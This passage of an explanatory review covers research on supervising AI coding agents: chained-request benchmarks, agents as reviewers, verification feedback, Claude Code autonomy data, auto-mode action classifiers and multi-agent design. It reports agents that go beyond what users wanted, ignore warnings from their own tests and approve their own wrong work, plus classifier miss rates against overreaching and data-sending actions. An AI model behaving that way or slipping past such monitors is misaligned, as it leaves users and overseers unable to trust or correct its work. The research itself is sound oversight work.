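The researchers then took five models' silent misses and issued the next request as if nothing had happened. The table gives the failure rate of that next request, counting only failures of its own tests, not those it inherited.

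| Model | After verified work | After a silent miss | Same requests, from the developers' correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4% | 22% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 29% | 14% |
| Kimi K3 | 10% | 25% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 17% | 30% | not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 12% | 29% | not tested |

On average, the failure rate nearly tripled after a silent miss, from 9% to 27%. Part of that increase occurs because hard requests tend to follow one another. The last column removes this effect by using the same requests with a correct starting point. The remaining difference is 9 percentage points for Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3. The difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance.

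The difference was still 14 to 26 points when the next request did not touch the code of the missed one, which fits the researchers' explanation poorly. These subsets are small and the estimates rough, but they suggest that building directly on the faulty lines is not the only reason agents fail.

Additional failures made later requests more likely to fail. In the main runs, the agents' average success on a new request was 93% with no earlier failures in the chain, 88% with one, 82% with two and 74% with three or more. Chains with several failures are also harder, so the earlier failures don't account for the whole decline.

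### Why agents broke their own earlier work

In 44% of the chains that failed, the first failure included a regression. Most of these regressions (85%) broke something the agent itself had added or changed for an earlier request in the same chain. In 38% of first failures, the new feature passed all its tests and only older features broke, so a developer who tried only the new feature would not have noticed the problem.

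Cuadron and Gupta trace one case in cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three labels that turn a function into a command, two of which had to work even when used alone. GPT-5.6 did this correctly. Request 9 asked for a way to combine all three labels on one function. In its new conversation, GPT-5.6 searched the project's history for older behaviour, saw that the labels dated from the latest change, and concluded that there was nothing to preserve. It redesigned the labels, and a label used alone no longer created a command. The test for request 9 passed, but two tests from request 8 failed and kept failing to the end of the chain.

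The error came partly from the wording of request 9, not just from carelessness. The request stated that one label completes the command and the other two only add details to it, but it didn't mention labels used alone. GPT-6 Astra and three other models broke the same two tests. Request 9 was an incomplete instruction that lacked a constraint, and the agent had no memory of request 8, which could have supplied it.

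A real project would usually have kept a test from request 8. In BOBA-Bench, the hidden tests never enter the project, and the agents' instructions forbid them to modify tests. In a side experiment, Cuadron and Gupta left the tests of completed requests where the agents could see them. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 then succeeded on the next request 4 to 5 percentage points more often, whether they were building on their own code or the developers'. They had been failing about 6% of the time, so the visible tests removed most of the failures. If a 98% success rate held for twenty requests, about 67% of chains would stay correct throughout (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). The visible tests also revealed names and conventions that later requests relied on, so protection against regressions may not explain the whole gain.

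Memory probably matters too. In earlier runs, the researchers let one conversation continue through all twenty requests. Fable 5 then got every request right in 66% of chains, compared with 36% when each request started a new conversation. The figures were 52% and 36% for GPT-6 Astra, 48% and 33% for Kimi K3, and 44% and 33% for GPT-5.6. The researchers caution against treating completion figures from the two set-ups as interchangeable, and other settings may also have differed. But the gaps are large enough to suggest that part of the decline comes from starting each request without the earlier conversation. A written record of past decisions, like the one in OpenAI's 25-hour run, might prevent some of that decline, but the experiment didn't include one.

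The agents' own testing helped little. They ran tests before 97% of submissions, yet 8.3% of the submissions that followed a passing test run were silent misses or regressions, hardly lower than the 8.6% for all submissions. An agent that has misunderstood a request will write tests that contain the same misunderstanding. Agents also sometimes ignore warnings from their own tests. In at least 43 of 300 silent misses that Cuadron and Gupta sampled from the earlier runs, the agent's test output had already named a test that later failed in the hidden check.

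### How many failures the benchmark caused

Models wrote and audited all the requests, and no person has yet reviewed them, so some may omit something that the hidden tests demand. Cuadron and Gupta had one language model look for the cause of each of the 4,787 failures on first attempts, and a second model rerun the doubtful cases. The second model judged that in 795 of the 4,787 failures (17%), the test was stricter than the request or conflicted with it. If the same share applied to first failures, the agents' true failure rate per request would be about 3.8% instead of 4.6%, and 46% of chains would stay correct throughout instead of 39%. The share of correct chains would still fall steeply over twenty requests. However, the 17% figure depends on a model's judgement, and in an earlier round two models chose the same cause only 55% of the time.

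The developers' own solutions pass every hidden test, so every chain can be completed, but the developers knew what the tests checked. The researchers removed 14 chains after finding tests that depended on how the developers had implemented an earlier request, and similar cases may remain.

The paper is a preprint, and its projects are all in Python and mostly small. The typical project had about 420 lines of code at the start of its first chain. The shop's software is surely much larger, with more features for an agent to break, and few developers write 500 precise words of instructions for a 50-line change. The benchmark mainly uses a simple harness, mini-swe-agent, but a richer harness did not help. In a comparison on 58 chains, none of four models completed more chains with the command-line version of Codex or two other harnesses.

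Three Claude models could also reproduce 14–19% of sampled passages from these projects almost word for word, so their training data evidently included this code. Cuadron and Gupta found no sign that the models did better on the projects they had memorised, although the samples were too small to rule this out.

### Agents as reviewers

If an agent can't be trusted to judge its own work, a second agent might review it, but agents did barely better than chance as reviewers in a test by Cuadron and Gupta. Each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 finished implementations. Half were wrong, and for each wrong one, the set included a correct one that the same model had written in another attempt at the same request. Reviewers could run the code and write tests before they accepted or rejected it. They were right 53% of the time.

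The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, while the three GPT models rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. The GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37–52% of those by other models.

The task was harder than everyday code review. Every wrong implementation had already passed its author's own checks, and some violated only requirements missing from the request. The result may understate how well agents catch obvious mistakes, but those mistakes don't reach the end of a run unnoticed.

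Claude Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer, rejecting 23% of the wrong implementations and 8% of the correct ones. Of 100 ordinary submissions, about 9 would be wrong. It would reject about 2 of those and miss the other 7, and it would also reject about 7 of the 91 correct ones. The developer would get about nine warnings, two of them justified.

### What one message from outside achieves

Cuadron and Gupta next added an outside check. Whenever a request left hidden tests failing, they gave the agent that request again in a fresh conversation and told it that external verification had failed, but not what was wrong. The agent had one chance to repair the code before the next request, but no chance after the twentieth.

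The share of chains that ended correct rose from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3 gained the most, 22 points. The three GPT models gained between 1 and 4 points, small enough to be chance. The share of newly failing tests that passed again after the next request was 8–30% without the message and 28–60% with it, depending on the model.

The repairs also raised the share of chains with at least one regression by 3 to 9 percentage points, because an agent with no memory of writing the code can break one thing while fixing another. A typical chain with repairs needed 8–35% more model calls.

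When a repair worked, the mistake no longer seemed to hurt later requests. In the runs with one continuous conversation, the request after a repaired mistake failed 3–12% of the time, about as often as after verified work, compared with 23–31% after a failed repair. The repaired mistakes may have been milder, but restarting the conversation without any message did not help, so the verdict itself seems to have mattered.

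A more specific message helped much more. The researchers restored the code after each failed request and tried different messages on it. The table shows the share of misses that two models repaired.

| Model | "Verification failed", one round | "Verification failed", up to four rounds | Failing tests named, one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% | 29% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13% | 14% | 37% |

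Naming the failing tests once achieved more than repeating the bare verdict four times. It also made the agents change more code, and in about 12% of these rounds they broke something that had worked, compared with 5–7% after the bare verdict. For the shop's developer, "invoices without a tax number no longer open" is a better message than "it's broken", but she should also check that the other invoices still open.

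False alarms also affect chain completion. In runs with one continuous conversation, Cuadron and Gupta sent GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra the same message after some correct submissions. Wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered chain completion by at most two points, while wrongly rejecting half erased most of the gain. When the GPT models acted as reviewers, they rejected close to half of the correct work.

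All these verdicts came from hidden tests, which ran after every request, typically took less than 20 seconds, and never missed a fault that they covered. A human reviewer is slower and can review only so much code before losing focus, but can object to something that no test covers, such as an invoice layout that customers will find confusing. The 59% therefore doesn't estimate what human review would achieve. It comes closest to the situation of a team with a thorough test suite that the agent can't change, as when agents rewrote Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, against its existing tests.

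### What plans and guidance from people add

A test can only show that something is wrong, but a person can also explain what to do next. In *LongCLI-Bench*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of help on 20 large programming tasks from university assignments and real research and engineering work. They estimate that an expert would need more than 16 hours for the average task. No agent completed more than 17% of the tasks alone.

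The researchers gave two agents four kinds of help. In the first, "self-correction", the agent received the test results and tried again, for three rounds in total. In the second, it started with a plan from a person that contained no code. In the third, it could ask a person for guidance up to three times while working. The fourth combined the plan and the guidance.

| Help | Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex: tasks completed | Minutes per task | Claude Code with Opus 4.6: tasks completed | Minutes per task |
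|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9 | 17% | 18 |
| Self-correction with test results | 40% | 27 | 55% | 44 |
| Human plan | 42% | 11 | 58% | 15 |
| Human guidance | 45% | 26 | 58% | 40 |
| Plan and guidance | 50% | 22 | 62% | 35 |

The table in Feng and colleagues' paper doesn't support the abstract's claim that the gains from self-correction were marginal and those from human help significantly higher. Self-correction raised success by 25 points for Codex and 38 for Claude Code. Success with a plan and guidance together was only 10 and 7 points higher than with self-correction, and each of the 20 tasks is worth 5 points. The name "self-correction" is also misleading, because the agent learned from tests it hadn't written, which were an outside check like the message in BOBA-Bench.

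The plan raised success about as much as the test results did, but in well under half the time and without the agent having to fail first. The plans may have been unusually good, because the researchers had already produced a working solution to every task and knew which approaches would succeed. A developer planning work that nobody has done before wouldn't have that knowledge.

Repeated correction brought regressions here too. With Claude Code, the existing features still worked in 95% of the 20 tasks after the second round, but in 90% after the third. With Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, the figure rose from 95% to 100%. Each of these changes is a single task.

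The agents in LongCLI-Bench had complete requirements from the start, so the people who guided them never had to supply a missing fact or change their minds. *RealCLI* (2026), a newer benchmark, includes tasks in which information, constraints and decisions about risk arrive while the agent is working. These tasks are closer to a queue of twenty requests, where the developer may not realise that customers abroad have no tax number until after seeing the search page.

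## How experienced Claude Code users supervise it

The people who guided agents in LongCLI-Bench had a working solution to every task, but ordinary users don't have one and decide for themselves when to step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how Claude Code users make that decision and how their habits change with experience.

### What Anthropic measured

The study uses records from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their software. It couldn't link those calls into sessions, so it analysed each one separately.

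The study divides a Claude Code session into turns. A turn starts when Claude begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. In a session with full auto-approval, Claude acts without asking the user for approval. Experience means the number of sessions a user has had, not programming skill.

Claude judged how complex each task was, why each turn ended and whether a person was involved. Anthropic's staff didn't read the sessions, to protect users' privacy. The Claude Code figures cover only sessions in which a person exchanges messages with the agent. They leave out runs that other software starts, which probably include many of the longest.

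### How long Claude works between stops

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout the period, and only the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the new users' sessions may have lowered the figure.

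The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that users give Claude less autonomy than it could handle. It also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

Neither observation is strong evidence. Users may adopt new models gradually, which would smooth out any jumps. As Anthropic acknowledges, METR's five-hour figure measures how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the agent works. A 50% success rate also gives users little reason to leave an agent unsupervised.

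### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic explains both trends by noting that a user who approves every action can stop a mistake by refusing permission and so rarely needs to interrupt, while a user who lets Claude run has to step in when something goes wrong. On this view, the extra interruptions show that experienced users still monitor the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less favourable, noting that these users don't intervene much more often. Experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and Anthropic can't tell whether they were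 watching.

This style also depends on someone being present while the agent works. If the shop's developer turns on auto-approval and goes to bed, she is no longer approving the agent's actions and can't interrupt it while she sleeps.

In the API sample, people were less involved in harder work. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement that wasn't there. Only 0.8% of the sampled calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

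### When Claude stops to ask

Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table gives the most common reasons for both kinds of stop, as Claude classified them.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
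| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

These results are consistent with the experiments in which agents asked too little. Users interrupted Claude in fewer than one turn in ten, so Claude could ask questions more often than that and still miss many gaps. Anthropic also notes that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

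In nearly a third of the interruptions, users supplied context or corrections, some of which might have been included in a fuller specification. Nobody would be there to supply them during an overnight run. The developer can also prevent some of Claude's own stops, for example by setting up a test account before she leaves.

### Why the data can't show which style works better

Anthropic did not compare the quality of work from users who approved each action with that from users who didn't. Such a comparison would not by itself show whether approval affected quality, because users chose their own tasks and supervision style. For example, someone may turn on auto-approval because a task is easy to test, and the work may succeed for the same reason.

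The experienced users are also an unusual group. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so a user needed about five sessions a day to reach 750. People who found the agent unreliable had probably stopped using it long before that. Because Claude Code asked for approval by default, some of the shift may only reflect users discovering the setting that turns this off.

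A higher interruption rate is just as hard to interpret. It could mean that experienced users notice mistakes sooner, or that they attempt harder tasks on which Claude makes more mistakes.

Among Anthropic employees, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Anthropic released new models in that period, including Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A better model would raise success and reduce the need to intervene even if supervision made no difference. To separate the effect of supervision from that of better models, researchers would have to assign supervision styles at random, give each group the same tasks and grade the results with hidden tests.

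Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports results from about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average.

Claude also rated how well each user understood the subject of the task. It counted a session as a verified success if it judged that the user had reached the goal and it found firm evidence of this, such as passing tests. Users rated as novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for those rated intermediate or higher. The gap remained when Anthropic compared similar tasks. Claude took 12 actions per prompt from an expert and five per prompt from a novice.

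Better results therefore coincided with longer stretches of independent work, but the independence may not have caused them, since people who know their subject can write better instructions. The expertise ratings may also be partly circular, because Claude based them on how precisely users framed their requests and on who corrected whom. A user could look like a novice because their session went badly.

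### Why developers stop approving each action

An agent that needs approval spends much of its time waiting. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted environment and needed no permission. The other 720, about one in 14, would each have stopped the agent until a person answered. The ratio depends on the settings, but at this rate an unattended overnight run would stall soon after it started.

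People are slow to respond even during the day. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, agents that employees directed interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that these agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, which includes new instructions as well as approvals.

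Fatigue is the other common reason. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission requests, and the company's later figure is 97%. These rates alone don't prove fatigue, since OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 99.1% of the requests it received. The falling refusal rate among Anthropic's paid testers is better evidence of fatigue.

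Users also avoid permission requests. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found similarly broad rules among OpenAI's staff. Without automatic review, many users would therefore likely run commands with no review.

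### How auto mode reviews actions

In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews some of Claude's actions in place of the user. Claude can read and search files without review. It can also edit files in the project folder without review, because the user can inspect and undo those edits later. The classifier reviews the rest, including web requests, most commands and starting sub-agents.

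A quick first check clears most of these actions. If it flags one, the classifier reasons at greater length about what the action would do and whether the user authorised it. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway it towards a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

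Anthropic published error rates from three tests.

| Actions tested | Number | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Allowed the action | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Allowed the action | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant one for the shop's developer, but also the least certain, because with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

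The longer second check causes some of the misses. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of the same real cases, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Anthropic accepted more misses to reduce interruptions. Even at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a long run with about 5,000 harmless actions would produce twenty blocks, enough for Claude Code to return to manual approval.

Anthropic's August 2026 tests were more favourable to auto mode. Besides the experiment with paid testers, the company examined real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is the closest thing to a comparison of supervision styles in real use, but users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the company left out unflagged sessions.

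OpenAI's version, Auto-review, works similarly. In tests with invented cases, it stopped 90.3% of actions in which the agent overstepped. Of the 720 requests in the illustration, it rejected seven. Codex found a safer way forward for four of them, and only three requests reached the user. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the system does not guarantee security, and Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

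In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

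### What happened to human review when output doubled

Auto mode checks for dangerous actions, not whether the code does what the user wanted. Someone still has to check that, and agents can produce code faster than people can read it. According to Wilmers and colleagues, even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits on use. By April 2026, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

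| Measure | Before the rise | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer doubled, though AI may not have caused all of the increase. After allowing for company-wide changes, He et al. estimate that AI use raised output per developer by a factor of about 1.5.

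The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32%, so the number without human review grew roughly nine times.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and approved the extra changes without comment. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than the same author's other pull requests that month.

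The quality measures showed no sudden decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures count only problems that someone notices and deals with soon. They miss undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain, which are the problems one would most expect from less thorough review. The results therefore don't rule out harm to quality. They also come from a single company, and an unusually enthusiastic one.

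Less complete evidence from open-source software points the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects by AI developers and found that people usually reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By contrast, at the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as comparable ones by the same author, so the decline in review there affected all code.

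Teams are turning to automated review. At OpenAI, software reviews every pull request. In interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers suggested that teams adopt AI review because the volume of changes is growing. A quarter of the respondents to the paper's survey used AI to decide which parts of a change to focus on. This saves effort only if the AI picks the right parts, and in Cuadron and Gupta's difficult test, agents were barely better than chance as reviewers.

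### Moving the main checkpoint to the plan

People who can't read all the code could spend more of their time on the plan. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, recommends putting the most important human checkpoint at the planning stage. GitLab argues that by the time an agent has written the code, it has already settled the approach, scope and assumptions. A reviewer may catch errors in the code but will rarely reverse a bad plan. A person should therefore approve the approach, the criteria for success and the unusual cases before the agent starts. The code review can then be lighter and mainly confirm that the agent followed the plan.

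Claude Code users already make most of the planning decisions, and they reject plans far more often than individual actions. A plan is also much shorter than the resulting code. For the invoice task, the plan might be two pages long and the pull request thousands of lines.

GitLab's recommendation is untested advice. GitLab mentions teams that work this way but gives no figures on how their projects turned out. The timing experiments support settling the goal early, and plans written by people raised success in LongCLI-Bench. But those people had already solved the task, while someone reviewing an agent's plan usually hasn't and still has to notice what is missing from it.

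*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested user involvement more directly, with an AI assistant for everyday tasks, and found mixed results. In one case, the assistant missed a transaction because users couldn't edit its automatic plan. In others, users made the plan worse by changing it. When the assistant chose a travel itinerary, people got more accurate results if they could also intervene while it carried out the plan. The tasks were short and didn't involve programming, so these results are weak evidence about overnight coding runs.

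The least certain part of the advice is that a good plan allows a lighter code review. In BOBA-Bench, agents made silent misses even with requests of about 500 words. To test this directly, researchers could give reviewers a fixed amount of time, have some review the plan and others the finished code, and then run hidden tests on both sets of results.

GitLab also recommends adjusting the review effort to the stakes. A small change that is easy to undo needs little review at either stage. For the invoice task, the developer could write down what she will check in the morning while she reviews the plan, such as whether ten old invoices from different years still open. She would still need to read the code that changes customer records, because the agent could carry out a sound plan incorrectly.

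## How well sub-agents work and what they need to be told

A lead agent may hand parts of the plan for a large task to sub-agents. It writes their instructions, usually without a person reading them first. The sub-agents lack anything the shop's developer left out of her own instructions, and the lead agent may leave out more.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how the company ran into this problem. The system is part of Claude's Research feature, which answers questions by searching the web and a user's connected documents.

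### How the system divides a question

A question passes through the system in five steps:

1. The lead agent works out an approach and saves its plan to memory, because the harness cuts off its context window at 200,000 tokens.
2. It starts several sub-agents, typically three to five, and gives each one part of the question.
3. Each sub-agent searches in its own context window, judges the results, adjusts its searches and returns its findings.
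4. The lead agent combines the findings. If something is missing, it changes its plan or starts more sub-agents.
5. A separate agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources.

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. Anthropic didn't publish the scores, so the gain could be from 10 to 19 points or from 50 to 95. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its sub-agents and found the answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

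In Anthropic's data, multi-agent systems also used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents. Single agents used about 4 times as many as ordinary chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

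The 90.2% figure therefore can't show whether a team beats a single agent with four times its usual budget. The result is also old, since Anthropic has replaced both models several times.

### From a vague assignment to a usable one

At first, the lead agent could write instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent investigated the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The instruction didn't specify a time period, and none of the sub-agents knew what the others were doing.

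Anthropic concluded that each sub-agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Suppose a user wants to know what the shortage cost carmakers and whether it could happen again. The lead agent might give one sub-agent this assignment:

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find out how many vehicles each of the ten largest carmakers failed to build in 2021 and 2022 because chips were missing |
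| Output format | A table with the carmaker, the number, the period and the source; write "not found" if there is no figure |
| Tools and sources | Search the web; prefer annual reports and official filings, then news agencies; ignore pages that name no source |
| Boundaries | Leave out the causes of the shortage and everything after 2022, which other sub-agents cover; stop after 15 searches |

The boundaries would have prevented the duplicated work. Reporting "not found" lets the lead agent tell a real gap from an oversight. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early agents preferred pages written to rank high in search engines over academic papers and other authoritative sources, and the line on sources addresses this.

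The limit of 15 searches follows Anthropic's rules on effort. Early lead agents sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question, so Anthropic told them to use one agent and 3–10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents with 10–15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten sub-agents only for complex research.

A complete assignment mattered even more because the lead agent couldn't steer its sub-agents while they worked. It had to wait for the whole batch to finish before starting more, and the sub-agents couldn't coordinate with each other. Anthropic published no test of the four parts, so it is unclear how much each one helps.

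Instructions for coding work can have the same parts. For the invoice task, "find everything that touches invoices" could become "List every function that reads or writes an invoice, with its file and line number. Include the refund code. Don't change anything, and leave the email templates to another sub-agent."

The lead agent can also lose information when it retells what a sub-agent reported. Anthropic suggests that sub-agents save long results, such as code or reports, to files and return only a reference. The next agent can then read the original.

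### Why developers use sub-agents

The main reason to use sub-agents is that they have separate context windows. This leaves the lead agent more room for the rest of the task, so it needs compaction less often.

Parallel work also saves time. Anthropic reports that running sub-agents at the same time, and letting each use several tools at once, cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. This matters more to a user waiting for an answer than to a developer who leaves the agent running overnight.

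Developers can also give sub-agents specialised roles, with different tools, instructions or models. Anthropic's research system uses a cheaper model for the searches and a separate agent for the citations. But specialisation means more handovers. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes teams that built separate agents for planning, execution, review and iteration. Those agents lost context at every handover and used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic advises developers to start with a single agent and add others only in a few situations.

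### Cognition's objection

One day before Anthropic described its research system, Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, published an argument against such designs, *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). It gives the hypothetical example of a lead agent that has to build a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. The lead agent asks one sub-agent for a moving background with green pipes and another for a bird that moves up and down. The first makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the one in the game, so the lead agent has to combine two parts that don't fit.

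Yan wants every agent to see the full history of the work, because the lead agent learns things from later messages and its own tool calls that aren't in the user's original request. Even then, two sub-agents working at the same time can't see each other's choices. They might produce a bird and a background that are each correct but drawn in different styles. Yan writes that "actions carry implicit decisions" and that conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

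In the shop's software, one sub-agent might rewrite the invoice page while another rewrites the monthly tax report. Tax of 20% on three items at €1.99 each comes to €1.20 if the program rounds the tax on each item, but €1.19 if it rounds only the total. If the two sub-agents round differently, the page and the report will show different amounts of tax, even though neither sub-agent has broken an instruction.

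Yan's alternative was a single agent that works through the task step by step, with a separate model to compact the history if it grows too long. He admitted that this is hard to get right.

The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic also wrote that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can do in parallel, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating with each other. Yan noted that Claude Code's sub-agents at that time usually only answered questions and wrote no code. A sub-agent that only reads makes fewer decisions that can clash with another agent's.

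By April 2026, Cognition was using several agents itself. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reports that this setup works best when only one agent writes and the others advise or review. Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. The review agent works best without any context from Devin's session, which keeps its own context short and free of inherited assumptions. Yan doesn't say how many false alarms it raises, and in Cuadron and Gupta's harder test, agents were barely better than chance at reviewing.

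Cognition also lets a lead Devin divide larger tasks among other Devins. The lead agents tended to prescribe too much, which did harm when they didn't know the code well. They also assumed that their sub-agents could see what they had seen. Sub-agents didn't share discoveries that were important to the others unless Cognition had designed the system to make them.

This qualifies Anthropic's advice on detailed assignments. A lead agent can safely specify the goal, the limits and the form of the result in detail. If it hasn't read the code, it should probably leave the method to the sub-agent. For the invoices, it should pass on the rounding rule, but it has no basis for choosing which functions to rewrite.

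### Single agents and teams on the same tasks

Anthropic and Cognition were both reporting on their own products. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents and teams under more controlled conditions. The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested single agents and four kinds of team:

- independent: the agents work separately, and the harness joins their outputs without comparing them
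- centralised: a lead agent divides the work, checks the results and combines them
- decentralised: the agents discuss the task in rounds until they reach a consensus
- hybrid: a lead agent directs the work, and the sub-agents can also exchange messages

The researchers ran nine models on four benchmarks and eight of those models on two more, for 260 combinations in total. All systems had the same tools and task instructions. They also matched the total computing budget across systems, so each agent in a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone.

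The table gives average success rates. A few are calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (company analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on web pages) | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% | 28% | not given |
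| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

Teams scored much higher than single agents on financial analysis (63% versus 35%) and much lower on PlanCraft (17% versus 57%). The paper's headline figures of +80.8% and −70% are these differences expressed as relative changes. Averaged over all benchmarks and kinds of team, the difference from single agents was −0.3%.

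The records of individual runs suggest why. A question about a company merger divides easily into parts that agents can work on without waiting for each other. One agent can read the news and regulatory announcements, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations.

In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was necessary, and the agents used up budget on messages to each other that they needed for the work.

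Software repairs are closest to the invoice task, and every kind of team did slightly worse on them than a single agent. The loss was small for teams with a lead agent, and a gap of one or two points means little because each model attempted only 20 of these tasks in each arrangement. Still, the results don't suggest that dividing a normal repair makes it more likely to succeed.

### Limits of the comparison

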